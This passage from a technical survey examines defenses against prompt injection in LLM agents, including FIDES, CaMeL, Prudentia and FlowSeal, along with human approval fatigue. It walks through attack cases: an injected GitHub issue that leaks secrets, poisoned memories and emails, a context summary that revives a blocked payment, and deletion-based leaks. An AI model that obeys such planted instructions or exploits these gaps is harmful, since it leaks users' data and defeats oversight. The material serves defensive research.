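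The plan can still contain branches, such as a line of code that sends a reminder only if a bill is overdue, but the planner has to write both outcomes before it knows which will apply. It can't read a to-do list and then write new steps for the tasks it finds there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* notes that both CaMeL and FIDES struggle when untrusted data specifies the steps.

CaMeL also labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before each tool call. In the example with Bob's address, the label would show that the address came from a channel where outsiders could post, and the policy could block the message. Because CaMeL fixes the plan in advance, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues can examine every path through the plan before any tool runs, and reject a plan that could send a message to an untrusted recipient.

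*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes f-secure, a system that lets the planner choose one step at a time and read trusted results before choosing the next. In one example, the user asks the agent to find emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search returns emails from two colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker. The system shows the planner only the colleagues' emails, so the planner can correctly decide to notify the manager.

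Wu and colleagues prove that untrusted data can't affect the plan in their formal model. Let q be the user's request, π a sequence of steps, and Q₁ and Q₂ two collections of information that contain the same trusted data. Then

$$
\Pr[\pi \mid q, Q_1] = \Pr[\pi \mid q, Q_2]
$$

so changing the attacker's email can't make any plan more or less likely. Costa and colleagues object that the practical version still lets untrusted data affect the plan indirectly. One possible route is through errors, because the planner writes a new step when one fails, and untrusted data may be able to cause a failure.

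Even if the proof holds in practice, it covers only the plan. An attacker can still corrupt the quarantined model's answers, and f-secure doesn't check whether untrusted data ends up in a sensitive argument. It also can't complete a task that requires the planner to act on untrusted text. If the $1,024 budget had come from an untrusted supplier, the planner could not have used it to determine that it needed to notify the manager.

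*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) tries to fix both problems. A trusted agent uses names such as `#DATA0` for untrusted results and asks a separate untrusted agent to process them. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the untrusted agent may have some tools, such as web search, but it can't use the user's private accounts. The program warns the user before untrusted data goes into a privileged tool call or the final answer.

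The trusted agent can also ask to follow instructions in untrusted text. Suppose a user asks it to find and follow a software installation guide. The program shows the user the text and its source, and adds the text to the trusted agent's context only if the user approves. This makes the task possible, but a user who approves a malicious guide gives its author the agent's full privileges.

With GPT-4o, Prompt Flow Integrity completed 62% of the AgentDojo tasks without a successful attack, compared with 40% for Kim and colleagues' own version of f-secure. They had added attacks to the benchmark that plant false information or phishing links without giving the agent any instructions. They also counted an attack as stopped whenever Prompt Flow Integrity warned the user. Their version of f-secure gave no warnings, so the comparison favors Prompt Flow Integrity if real users would approve some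 of the harmful requests.

The four designs allow the following:

| Design | What the planner may use to choose later steps |
|---|---|
| CaMeL | Only the original request, though branches written in advance can depend on results |
| f-secure | The request and trusted results |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | The request, trusted results and any untrusted text that the user approves |
| FIDES | The request, trusted results and any variable the planner opens, which may restrict its later calls |

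### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. Developers can add it to an existing agent. By default, it puts every result labeled untrusted into a variable and uses a separate model without tools to process the contents. That model can't carry on an exchange longer than one prompt and one answer. The announcement doesn't mention typed answers.

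Developers have to supply the information that the software's checks rely on:

- For each data source, they specify whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and whether it is public, private or personally identifying.
- For each sensitive tool, they specify whether it may run after the agent has read untrusted data, and the most confidential data it may receive.

Microsoft illustrates this with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. The agent can read reports, read and write files in the project, and post public comments. An attacker submits a report with a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and keys and post its contents as a comment. The developer has turned off automatic hiding, so the main model reads the instruction and follows it. The agent is allowed to read the file, but the file's private label then makes the whole context private. The comment tool accepts only public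 data, so the program blocks the comment or asks the user to approve it. The program would also have blocked an attempt to change a file, because the developer had set the file-writing tool to refuse untrusted data.

The example also shows how easily a developer could leave a gap. Microsoft says FIDES won't post a comment while untrusted text is in the context, but the sample code for the comment tool sets only a confidentiality limit. A developer who also wants to stop an attacker from making the agent post harmless-looking public spam should set and test an integrity rule for that tool. The sample also labels the project's files as trusted, which is safe only if outsiders can't add text to them.

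The most serious risk is that a developer forgets to label a tool's results, because FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted and public. If an email tool's results are unlabeled, for example, the planner receives the emails in full and its context remains trusted, so an instruction in an email could trigger a consequential call that passes every check. Microsoft is considering making unlabeled data untrusted by default and has asked developers whether that would suit their agents. With that default, a forgotten label would block useful work instead of letting an attack through.

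## The cost in completed tasks and human approvals

A common objection to information-flow control is that it blocks legitimate work, such as paying a bill described in an untrusted file. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom built FIDES, put the reported losses on AgentDojo at up to 30% of tasks. Losses on a single suite can be much higher, as they were for the basic agent on the Slack tasks.

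They accept these figures but argue that the comparison behind them is unfair. The unrestricted agent in such tests runs every tool call without approval, which few developers would allow where a mistake could do serious harm. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only calls without asking but needs the user's approval for others. *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey from July 2026, likewise finds that commercial agents rely on users to approve actions as they come up. The tests therefore deny the restricted agent human help while ignoring how constantly the unrestricted agent would need it in practice.

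### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures that put both agents on the same terms. Let v(τᵢ) be the number of calls that need a person's approval in the agent's run on task i. The first measure is the approval load (they call it HITL load, for "human in the loop"), which adds up the approvals on completed tasks:

$$
\text{load} = \sum_{i\ \text{completed}} v(\tau_i)
$$

The second is TCR@k, the share of all n tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each:

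$$
\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\, i : \text{task } i \text{ completed and } v(\tau_i) \leq k \,\}\big|
$$

In an invented set of five runs, one agent needs approval for every consequential call. The other makes the same calls but tracks labels, and needs approval only when a call fails the policy check.

| Task | Completed? | Approvals without labels | Approvals with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
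| Look up a meeting time | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Pay a bill, with all details in the request | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Read some emails and send a summary | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Do three jobs listed in an email | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Book a hotel | No | 4 | 2 |

The load is 5 without labels and 4 with them, since the failed booking doesn't count. TCR@0 is 20% without labels and 40% with them, so labels double the completion rate when neither agent is allowed any approvals. At k = 1 both agents reach 60%, and with unlimited approvals both reach 80%. In the usual test, labels would appear to halve the completion rate, because the labeled agent's 40% with no approvals is compared with the other agent's 80% with unlimited approvals.

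The approval load excludes failed runs because a user would probably stop an agent that was getting nowhere. In the experiments, most failed runs consisted of repeated attempts at blocked actions. But with failed runs excluded, an agent that fails the tasks needing the most approvals will have a lower load, so the load is only meaningful alongside the completion rate.

### Prudentia

The planner in FIDES isn't given the policies that the program enforces, so it may open a hidden variable even when this will block a later step. Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, includes each tool's policy in the tool's description and has the planner track the label of its own context. Before opening a variable, the planner is supposed to call a planning tool and write down why it needs the contents and which calls it will make afterward.

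The planner can also ask the user to endorse the contents of a variable. Suppose a harmless email, labeled untrusted, lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential call. If the planner opens the email without endorsement, the planner's context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the program relabels it as trusted, the context stays trusted, and the agent can do all ten tasks after one interruption.

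Endorsement isn't always worth asking for. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link. Because neither job required a consequential call, Prudentia opened the untrusted descriptions without endorsement and finished without interrupting the user.

An injection can't make the agent skip a required approval, because ordinary code still checks every call. But a user can endorse an injected instruction by mistake. If an attacker had added an eleventh item to the to-do list and the user missed it, the agent could have carried it out without asking again. Approving calls one at a time would have given the user another chance to notice it. Endorsement replaces ten small decisions with one that matters much more, so the user needs to read the whole email before endorsing it.

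Prudentia has no matching option to relax a confidentiality label. Kolluri and colleagues reasoned that the user should approve each call because whether private data may be shared depends on the message and recipient.

### Results on AgentDojo

These are the results with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, averaged over five repetitions:

| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | Unlimited approvals | Approval load |
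|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| Basic with labels | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |

In the usual comparison, FIDES trails the basic agent by about 12 percentage points, because it completes 50.1% of the tasks without human help while the basic agent completes 62.5% with unlimited approvals. If neither agent may ask for help, FIDES leads by about 26 points. But allowing a single approval per task cuts Prudentia's lead over the basic agent from 35 points (k = 0) to 12 (k = 1), so its advantage is greatest when nobody is available to answer, or when the answers can't be trusted.

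With GPT-5 set to reason at length, Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks with no approvals, close to the 72.3% the basic agent completed with unlimited approvals. Prudentia's load was 7.3, compared with 41.3 for FIDES and 52.0 for the basic agent. The objection about lost tasks is therefore weak for this model, at least on AgentDojo's tasks.

The planning doesn't help every model. With GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and Prudentia's approval load was three times as high. A Prudentia run on GPT-4o also cost roughly four to ten times as much as a run of the basic agent with labels, depending on the suite, though still only a few cents. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce the cost.

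### WASP

The same researchers tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, using copies of the software project site GitLab and the discussion forum Reddit. The user wants the agent to comment on a post or upvote it. The attacker has put instructions in the text of a post or project issue, with goals such as getting access to the user's project. There are 48 cases on GitLab and 36 on Reddit.

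Across four OpenAI models, attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 29% of the GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of the Reddit cases, but never diverted Prudentia. The basic agent averaged about three approvals per task on GitLab and between one and two on Reddit, while Prudentia needed none. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks in every comparison. The injected instructions often confused the basic agent, which completed 25.0% of tasks with o3-mini on Reddit, compared with 58.3% for Prudentia.

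WASP suits this design unusually well because an agent can upvote a post, or leave a comment the user has dictated, without reading the post. The program hid everything visitors had written and left the site's own buttons and text boxes visible, so the planner's context stayed trusted. FIDES did about as well, so the result mostly supports hiding untrusted text, and we can learn little from it about Prudentia's planning. Hiding text also depends on correct labels for each part of the page, which are much harder to obtain when an agent works from screenshots of arbitrary programs.

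### Whether people approve the right actions

Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would approve the legitimate calls and reject any that came from an injection. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold, because people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Security researchers call this confirmation fatigue or approval fatigue.

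Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are presumably safe. To test how closely people look, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

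Anthropic published these figures to promote auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Even so, other evidence is consistent with the figures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review had failed in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure.

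Fewer prompts may not make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but about 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead.

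Most of the rules people chose were "ask me", so they still had to decide later, and they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. No attacker was involved, and some of the actions were fairly innocent, such as calling an airport to confirm a flight. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people judge approval requests better when they get fewer of them.

Better information in the prompt seems to help more, and provenance can supply it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injection makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the request looks fine because the tool and recipient are both permitted.

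They showed such requests to 80 volunteers, half of them harmful and half legitimate, in four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool and arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
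| Same facts, with the data's history linked to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The first and last rows differ greatly, but it is unclear whether linking the history works better than listing it in order. Linking did better by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. They would probably do worse in ordinary use, where attacks are rare and people have less reason to be suspicious.

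These findings weaken the case for the basic agent more than the case for labels, because the basic agent depends on a person to catch every attack, while an agent with labels depends on people only for the calls that fail a check. But untrusted data may have influenced those calls, so a careless approval can still let an attack through.

The basic agent in the comparison is also becoming less typical. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used auto mode by default. Its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the vendor had shown to the testers. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Leaving out tool results keeps injections away from the classifier, but it then can't tell whether the agent found a tool call's argument in a tool result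 or made it up. An automatic reviewer like this interrupts people much less than manual approval does, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that labels do. The autonomy measures would need to include such agents to reflect current practice.

### Endorsement without a person

Another way to avoid fatigue is to have a program do the endorsing. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, describe SA-CUA, an agent that operates ordinary software through the screen. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints colored text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. The planner needs the name, but an outsider wrote the post. SA-CUA handles this in two steps:

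1. A component that hasn't seen the name works out what an acceptable answer would be, using only trusted sources such as the planner's own knowledge or a list of trusted contacts.
2. Ordinary code compares the name with that expectation and relabels it as trusted only if they match.

No language model judges the name, so text in the name can't persuade one to approve it. An attacker can make the check fail but can't make it accept an arbitrary value. If the expectation allows several answers, however, the attacker may be able to choose among them. On one set of tasks, SA-CUA completed 86.2% with no successful attacks, while a version of CaMeL for computer use completed 18.5%.

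This works for short values that a trusted source can confirm. It wouldn't work for the email with ten jobs, because nothing else records what the jobs should be. For such cases, *Secure-CUA* (2026) proposes bounded endorsement, which specifies what untrusted information the agent may use and how it may use it. For example, a user could let the emailed list determine which documents the agent edits without letting it trigger payments.

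### Open-ended tasks

AgentDojo may understate how much work strict rules block, because its tasks are fairly predictable. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan. Costa and colleagues' percentages imply that about 20 are data dependent, which is a broader category. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defense can ignore all outside instructions with little effect on how many tasks the agent completes.

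Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each takes about seven steps on average, requires replanning, and can't be finished without following a legitimate instruction found along the way, such as a checkout page telling the agent to log in first. These are some of the results:

| Defense | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-4o |
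|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 58.3% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard (injection detector) | 10.0% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The completion rates are for runs without attacks. The defenses that block nearly all attacks also prevent the agent from completing most tasks, for different reasons. Tool Filter selects the tools at the start and often removes ones the agent needs later. Progent updates its rules on tool access as the agent works, but its errors build up until few useful tools remain. DRIFT starts with a plan and checks departures from it, which lets the agent complete more tasks. PIGuard often flags helpful instructions as attacks.

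Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's zero to its fixed plan. Ma and colleagues chose not to run CaMeL on these tasks because it would need extensive policies for each suite, so its zero may partly reflect how much setup it requires.

Meta SecAlign had the best balance of task completion and security, completing 55.0% of the tasks with an attack success rate of 9.0%. But the test used a single fixed attack template, and Meta SecAlign and spotlighting do far worse against adaptive attacks. The test is therefore least reliable as a measure of security for the defenses that look most practical in it.

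The test also rules out asking the user for approval, which Prudentia is designed to do. Agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, for instance before requesting a one-time login code by email, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. The completion rates for the restrictive defenses are therefore close to TCR@0, while the undefended agent runs consequential calls that a cautious developer would want someone to approve. Kolluri and colleagues object to this comparison. The study tested ten defenses, but neither FIDES nor Prudentia was among them. An agent that could ask for endorsement would probably complete more of these tasks. But each task depends on an outside instruction, so the agent might have to interrupt the user at least once whenever that instruction is labeled untrusted.

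## What information-flow guarantees cover and omit

Information-flow control makes an agent complete fewer tasks and ask for more user approvals, but it provides a two-part guarantee. If the agent's program enforces both trusted action and permitted flow, it will run a consequential call only if the parts of the call that the policy checks have trusted labels, and it will send data only to people listed as readers on the data's label. However, labels can be wrong, and information can travel in ways that labels don't track.

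### Non-interference and explicit secrecy

Non-interference is a strict definition of secrecy, under which private data may have no effect at all on what the public can see. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the data that the agent's tools can reach, and let d₁ ≈ d₂ mean that their public data is the same, though their private data may differ. If run(d) is the state after the agent finishes, non-interference requires that

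$$
d_1 \approx d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{run}(d_1) \approx \text{run}(d_2)
$$

Taint tracking enforces a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Take any sequence of steps that the agent could carry out, and let g be the combined effect of those steps on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$
d_1 \approx d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) \approx g(d_2)
$$

The weaker property applies the same steps to both states, but a real agent may choose different steps depending on the private data.

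Suppose a clinic's manager asks an agent to open a confidential test result and, if it is positive, to close the clinic's public booking page. The tool that closes the page takes no arguments. The table shows what the public would see:

| Steps | Result is positive | Result is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Close the page, whatever the result | Closed | Closed |
| Leave the page alone, whatever the result | Open | Open |
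| What the agent really does | Closed | Open |

Each of the first two rows is the same in both columns, so both sequences of steps satisfy explicit secrecy. The last row differs, which violates non-interference. The agent never sent the test result anywhere, but anyone who knows the manager's rule can learn it from the booking page, which makes this an indirect flow. The call passes the trusted action policy because the result came from a trusted source. It also passes the permitted flow policy, which checks the data in a call's arguments, because this call has none.

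Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would make agents nearly useless. Enforcing non-interference would essentially require the program to block every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private. They note that the designers of web browsers and of TaintDroid, which tracks private data on smartphones, have made the same compromise. Their model also leaves out side channels such as timing and the length of network packets, and their proof assumes the language model is deterministic.

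### A leak through deletions

Indirect flows can reveal much more than one bit. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim et al., 2026) describes an attack on an agent that holds someone's private records. The attacker shares a page that mixes true and invented entries about that person and asks the agent to delete the ones that don't match its records. The agent writes nothing private, but the entries it leaves on the page show the attacker which ones are true. The request comes from an outsider and looks ordinary, and it contains no prompt injection.

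FlowSeal, a defense by Shim and colleagues, puts a program between the agent and its tools. The program logs which private records the agent has read and intercepts every call that writes or shares something. If the destination isn't already authorized, a separate language model compares the proposed output with those records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". Shim and colleagues prove that no content derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorized destination unless this check is wrong. The guarantee therefore depends on that model's judgment, though it is never shown the attacker's conversation with the agent.

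FlowSeal reduced the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5% against an attack that disguises a request for private data as joint work on a shared document. With FlowSeal, 0% to 3.3% of private items leaked across all the simulated tests, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defenses. In a smaller test with live Gmail and Notion tools, the deletion attack caused leaks 34.7% of the time under an existing defense and never under FlowSeal. These tests assume trustworthy tools and correct ownership labels, and they exclude prompt injection.

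Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES, and they wrongly say that the model performs its policy checks. FIDES runs those checks in ordinary code. The basic taint-tracking loop might well stop the deletions, because the agent would request them from a context that contains private records. This would work only if the developer had written a policy that treats deleting an entry as sending information to everyone who can read the page.

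### The premises

That condition is one of several on which the guarantee depends:

| Premise | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Every source has the right label | Injections from a source labeled trusted pass the integrity checks, and private data labeled public can go to anyone |
| The policies cover every harmful action | The agent can take an uncovered action after reading anything |
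| The user is honest and wrote the whole request | An attacker's text that the user pasted in counts as the user's own instruction |
| The tools' code is honest | A tool can pass the check and then send the data somewhere else, or return false labels |
| The tools' descriptions are honest | An instruction hidden in a description enters the planner's context as trusted text |

Labels can be too strict or too permissive. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but someone may have shared it more widely, in which case the label only makes the agent too cautious. A label that is too permissive creates a security vulnerability. For example, mail servers can check that a message came from a colleague's address, but a message from an attacker who has taken over the colleague's account would pass the same check.

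In the design described in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026), the program labels each piece of data by the channel it arrived on, such as the user's prompt or an authenticated tool, and never by what the text claims about itself. An attacker who controls only the text therefore can't forge a label. But if the attacker takes over a trusted channel, everything from it gets a trusted label, and all later checks rely on that wrong label. When an important value such as an account number comes from an untrusted source, the design limits the damage by requiring two independent trusted sources to confirm it.

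Policies can fail in ways that are hard to notice. A web search sends the search terms outside the agent, even though it looks like reading, and the visit may show up in a website's traffic statistics. If the policy doesn't treat a search as sending data, the agent can leak a private name by searching for it. The example policies from Costa and colleagues also don't check replies to the user. A developer can add a check, but it would also block the many answers that draw on untrusted text.

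### Hard cases

Even when every premise holds, the guarantee allows some outcomes that a user would call failures. In the Project X errand, suppose the supplier's email contains an instruction to report a missed deadline as met, and the model that summarizes the email follows it. The user asked for the message and chose the recipient, so a policy that accepts an untrusted body lets the false report reach the manager. The program has enforced its policy correctly, because the policy controls who can cause a message and who can receive it, not whether the message is true. The summary is still labeled untrusted, so the program could at least show that label to the manager.

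The label on a yes/no answer in FIDES doesn't record how many such answers the planner has read, so small answers can add up. Thirty-four are enough to specify any ten-digit account number, since 2³⁴ is about 17 billion. An attacker can't easily exploit this, because the planner chooses the questions and would have to ask about the number piece by piece. Still, to limit the total strictly, a developer needs a program that counts the bits the planner has read and treats the context as fully untrusted once they exceed the limit.

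A web page often mixes the site's own text with posts from its users. If the program gives the whole page one label, it has to choose between distrusting the site's own text and trusting strangers' posts. Labeling each field separately helps, though in their tests Costa and colleagues went only one level deep, so everything inside a nested field shared a label. They also describe a finer kind of integrity label, which lists everyone who could have written the data. Combining two pieces of data takes the union of their lists:

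$$
\{A, B, C\} \cup \{B, C, D\} = \{A, B, C, D\}
$$

A policy could then accept text that only the site's staff could have written. This still requires a tool that can identify who wrote each part of the page. A browser tool that returns the page as plain text loses that information.

Endorsement is risky because it changes the label without changing the text. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after an injection detector finds nothing, but they warn against weakening the guarantee too much this way. If the detector misses an injection, the planner treats it as trusted text, and everything derived from the document is trusted too. The guarantee is then no stronger than the detector, and adaptive attacks have repeatedly beaten detectors.

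Louck takes two rules for such relabeling from earlier work on information flow. Under robust declassification, an attacker who can influence only untrusted data must not be able to cause the release of private data. Louck applies the same idea to permission to act. Under transparent endorsement, only someone already trusted on a subject may raise the trust level of data about it, so a document can't raise its own. Louck's program also limits each endorsement to one payment. The user approves a specific tool, recipient and amount, and the approval works only once and doesn't cover an injection elsewhere in the document.

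### When an agent summarizes its context

These guarantees assume that labels stay attached to the data, but labels may be lost during a long task. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the conversation gets too long, many agents have a model summarize it and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. The summary can combine the user's request, the agent's plans and an attacker's text without showing where each came from.

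Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, all of which placed the summary in the conversation as a user message. This undermines defenses that infer an agent's permissions from the user's latest message. Fei and colleagues tested one such defense, Progent, in which a language model turns the request into a list of permitted tool calls. They had it write a new list for each request because agents then completed the user's second task in 41 of 60 sessions, compared with only 7 of 60 when the list was fixed at the start.

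In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. A summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and permits the payment.

More capable models usually flag an injected instruction when they write a summary, but they rarely flag a false fact. Two of them flagged the instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number or address. In another test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked about a notice that listed a different account but gave no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies that GPT-4o wrote from the summary allowed payment to the account in the notice in 91% of cases, and those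 that GPT-5.5 wrote allowed it in 59%. Policies written from the user's own messages never allowed it. When GPT-5.4 mini continued the task under a policy based on the summary, it paid the wrong account in 33 of 80 runs.

Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a defense allows a payment to the account in a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it allows one to the account in an attacker's record. If the defense has nothing but the text to go on, then

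$$
p_L - p_A \leq \text{TV}(P_L, P_A)
$$

The right side is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It is 0 if nobody could tell them apart and 1 if someone always could. If the distance is 0.1 and the defense accepts 90% of legitimate records, it must accept at least 80% of forged ones. A defender can do better only by using information outside the text, such as a verified record of who sent it.

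The fix gives the agent and the defense different inputs. The agent continues from the summary, while the defense receives only the user's original messages, which a program authenticates on arrival and copies unchanged. In 40 attacked AgentDojo runs, the attacker succeeded 7 times when Progent used the summary and never with the fix. Moving the summary from a user message to a tool message also stopped every attack in this test, and the agent completed 18 tasks, compared with 19 with the fix. But the policy then no longer reflects the user's earlier requests, so when the user later asks to pay the rent, the policy may not restrict who receives the money.

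Other defenses also depended on how the program labeled the summary. An agent with spotlighting made the attacker's payment in 34 of 64 runs when the summary was a user message and in 5 of 64 when it was a marked tool result. CaMeL, which attaches labels to values, allowed the attack in 3 of 36 runs. In October 2026, OpenAI changed the reviewer that checks Codex's actions so that it attributes these summaries to the assistant instead of the user.

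A program that tracked labels through compaction would give the summary the join of the labels on everything the summarizing model had read. That is safe, but one untrusted email would then make the context untrusted for the rest of the session, even if the summary omitted the email. Keeping the user's messages separate from the summary avoids some of this loss of trust.

### When an agent writes to long-term memory

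Long-term memory can carry an injection into later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to an outside address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the preference might leak every later one, long after the email has left its context.

They tested this on 155 series of tasks by inserting a single poisoned tool result into each. All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees, and tailoring the poison to the memory system raised the success rate by about 2% to 31%. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the agent keeps retrieving the original entry, from propagation, where it acts on that entry and stores new ones that repeat the poison. Once the poison has propagated, deleting the original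 entry doesn't remove it from memory.

The success rate of a false-memory attack depends on several steps, which *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measures separately. It uses 700 pairs of a document and a false memory that an attacker might want an assistant to store about its user. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 meant to influence an agent's actions. When a later session retrieved the false memory, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. Each of these rates covers a single step. With all the steps combined, the attack changed the assistant's conversational behavior in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests that used a separate memory manager.

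Even without an attack, a memory can mislead an agent because its text may no longer show where a claim came from. "The user lives in Seattle" reads the same whether the user said it or it came from a stranger's document. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user stated a claim or it came from another source. They tested seven ways of writing memories on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories implied more authority than the source had. The other combination avoided the problem only because it stored none of the unauthorized claims.

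In a separate test, they gave agents a stored claim without its source and a task that required it. The agents acted on the claim 50.3% of the time when the user had never authorized it and 49.4% of the time when the user had, so they had no useful way to tell the cases apart. These are the results with different information about the source:

| What the agent received with the claim | Unauthorized actions | Authorized tasks completed |
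|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Source described in the memory's text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Strictest label from the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The last row shows the conservative rule of taint tracking applied to memory. It prevents most unauthorized actions, but the agent can hardly use its memory. Labeling each memory separately works much better, and a model can assign most of these labels correctly by finding the message that supports the memory. In a test that ran from conversation to action, such labels reduced unauthorized actions from 59 of 350 to none without reducing the number of tasks completed.

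The labels don't provide an information-flow guarantee because the agent's model can ignore them. GPT-5.4 mini took 33.1% of the unauthorized actions even when it had correct labels. Zhan and colleagues also didn't test attackers who tried to fool the model that assigns the labels. A developer who wanted a guarantee would need code that enforces the labels.

Louck proposes such enforcement and identifies three ways an attacker can make untrusted data look trusted:

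- The agent rewrites the outside text in its own words, and the program treats the result as the agent's own note.
- A trusted tool repeats the outside text in its output.
- Several untrusted entries repeat the same claim, which makes it look independently confirmed.

In tests on eight models, direct attacks through memory succeeded 84% of the time, and attacks using one of these three methods succeeded 68% of the time. The rates were identical with no defense and with a form of flow control that assumed stored memories were clean. This shows what happens when a memory system discards taint labels between sessions. It isn't a failure of taint tracking as Costa and colleagues define it, because their program also labels whatever a tool writes.

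Louck's program keeps the origin labels in its own record, outside the memory system, and marks anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted. No attack succeeded against it in these tests. The labels also survived in Mem0, a widely available memory system that rewrites what it stores. Attacks on Mem0 succeeded in 50% of runs without the defense and in none of 96 runs with it. The result depends on the labels being correct from the start, and the program isn't designed to stop false memories from biasing the agent's answers.

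Many current defenses address only a single session. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that existing defenses against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning, and that agents that write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit.

### When one agent hands work to another

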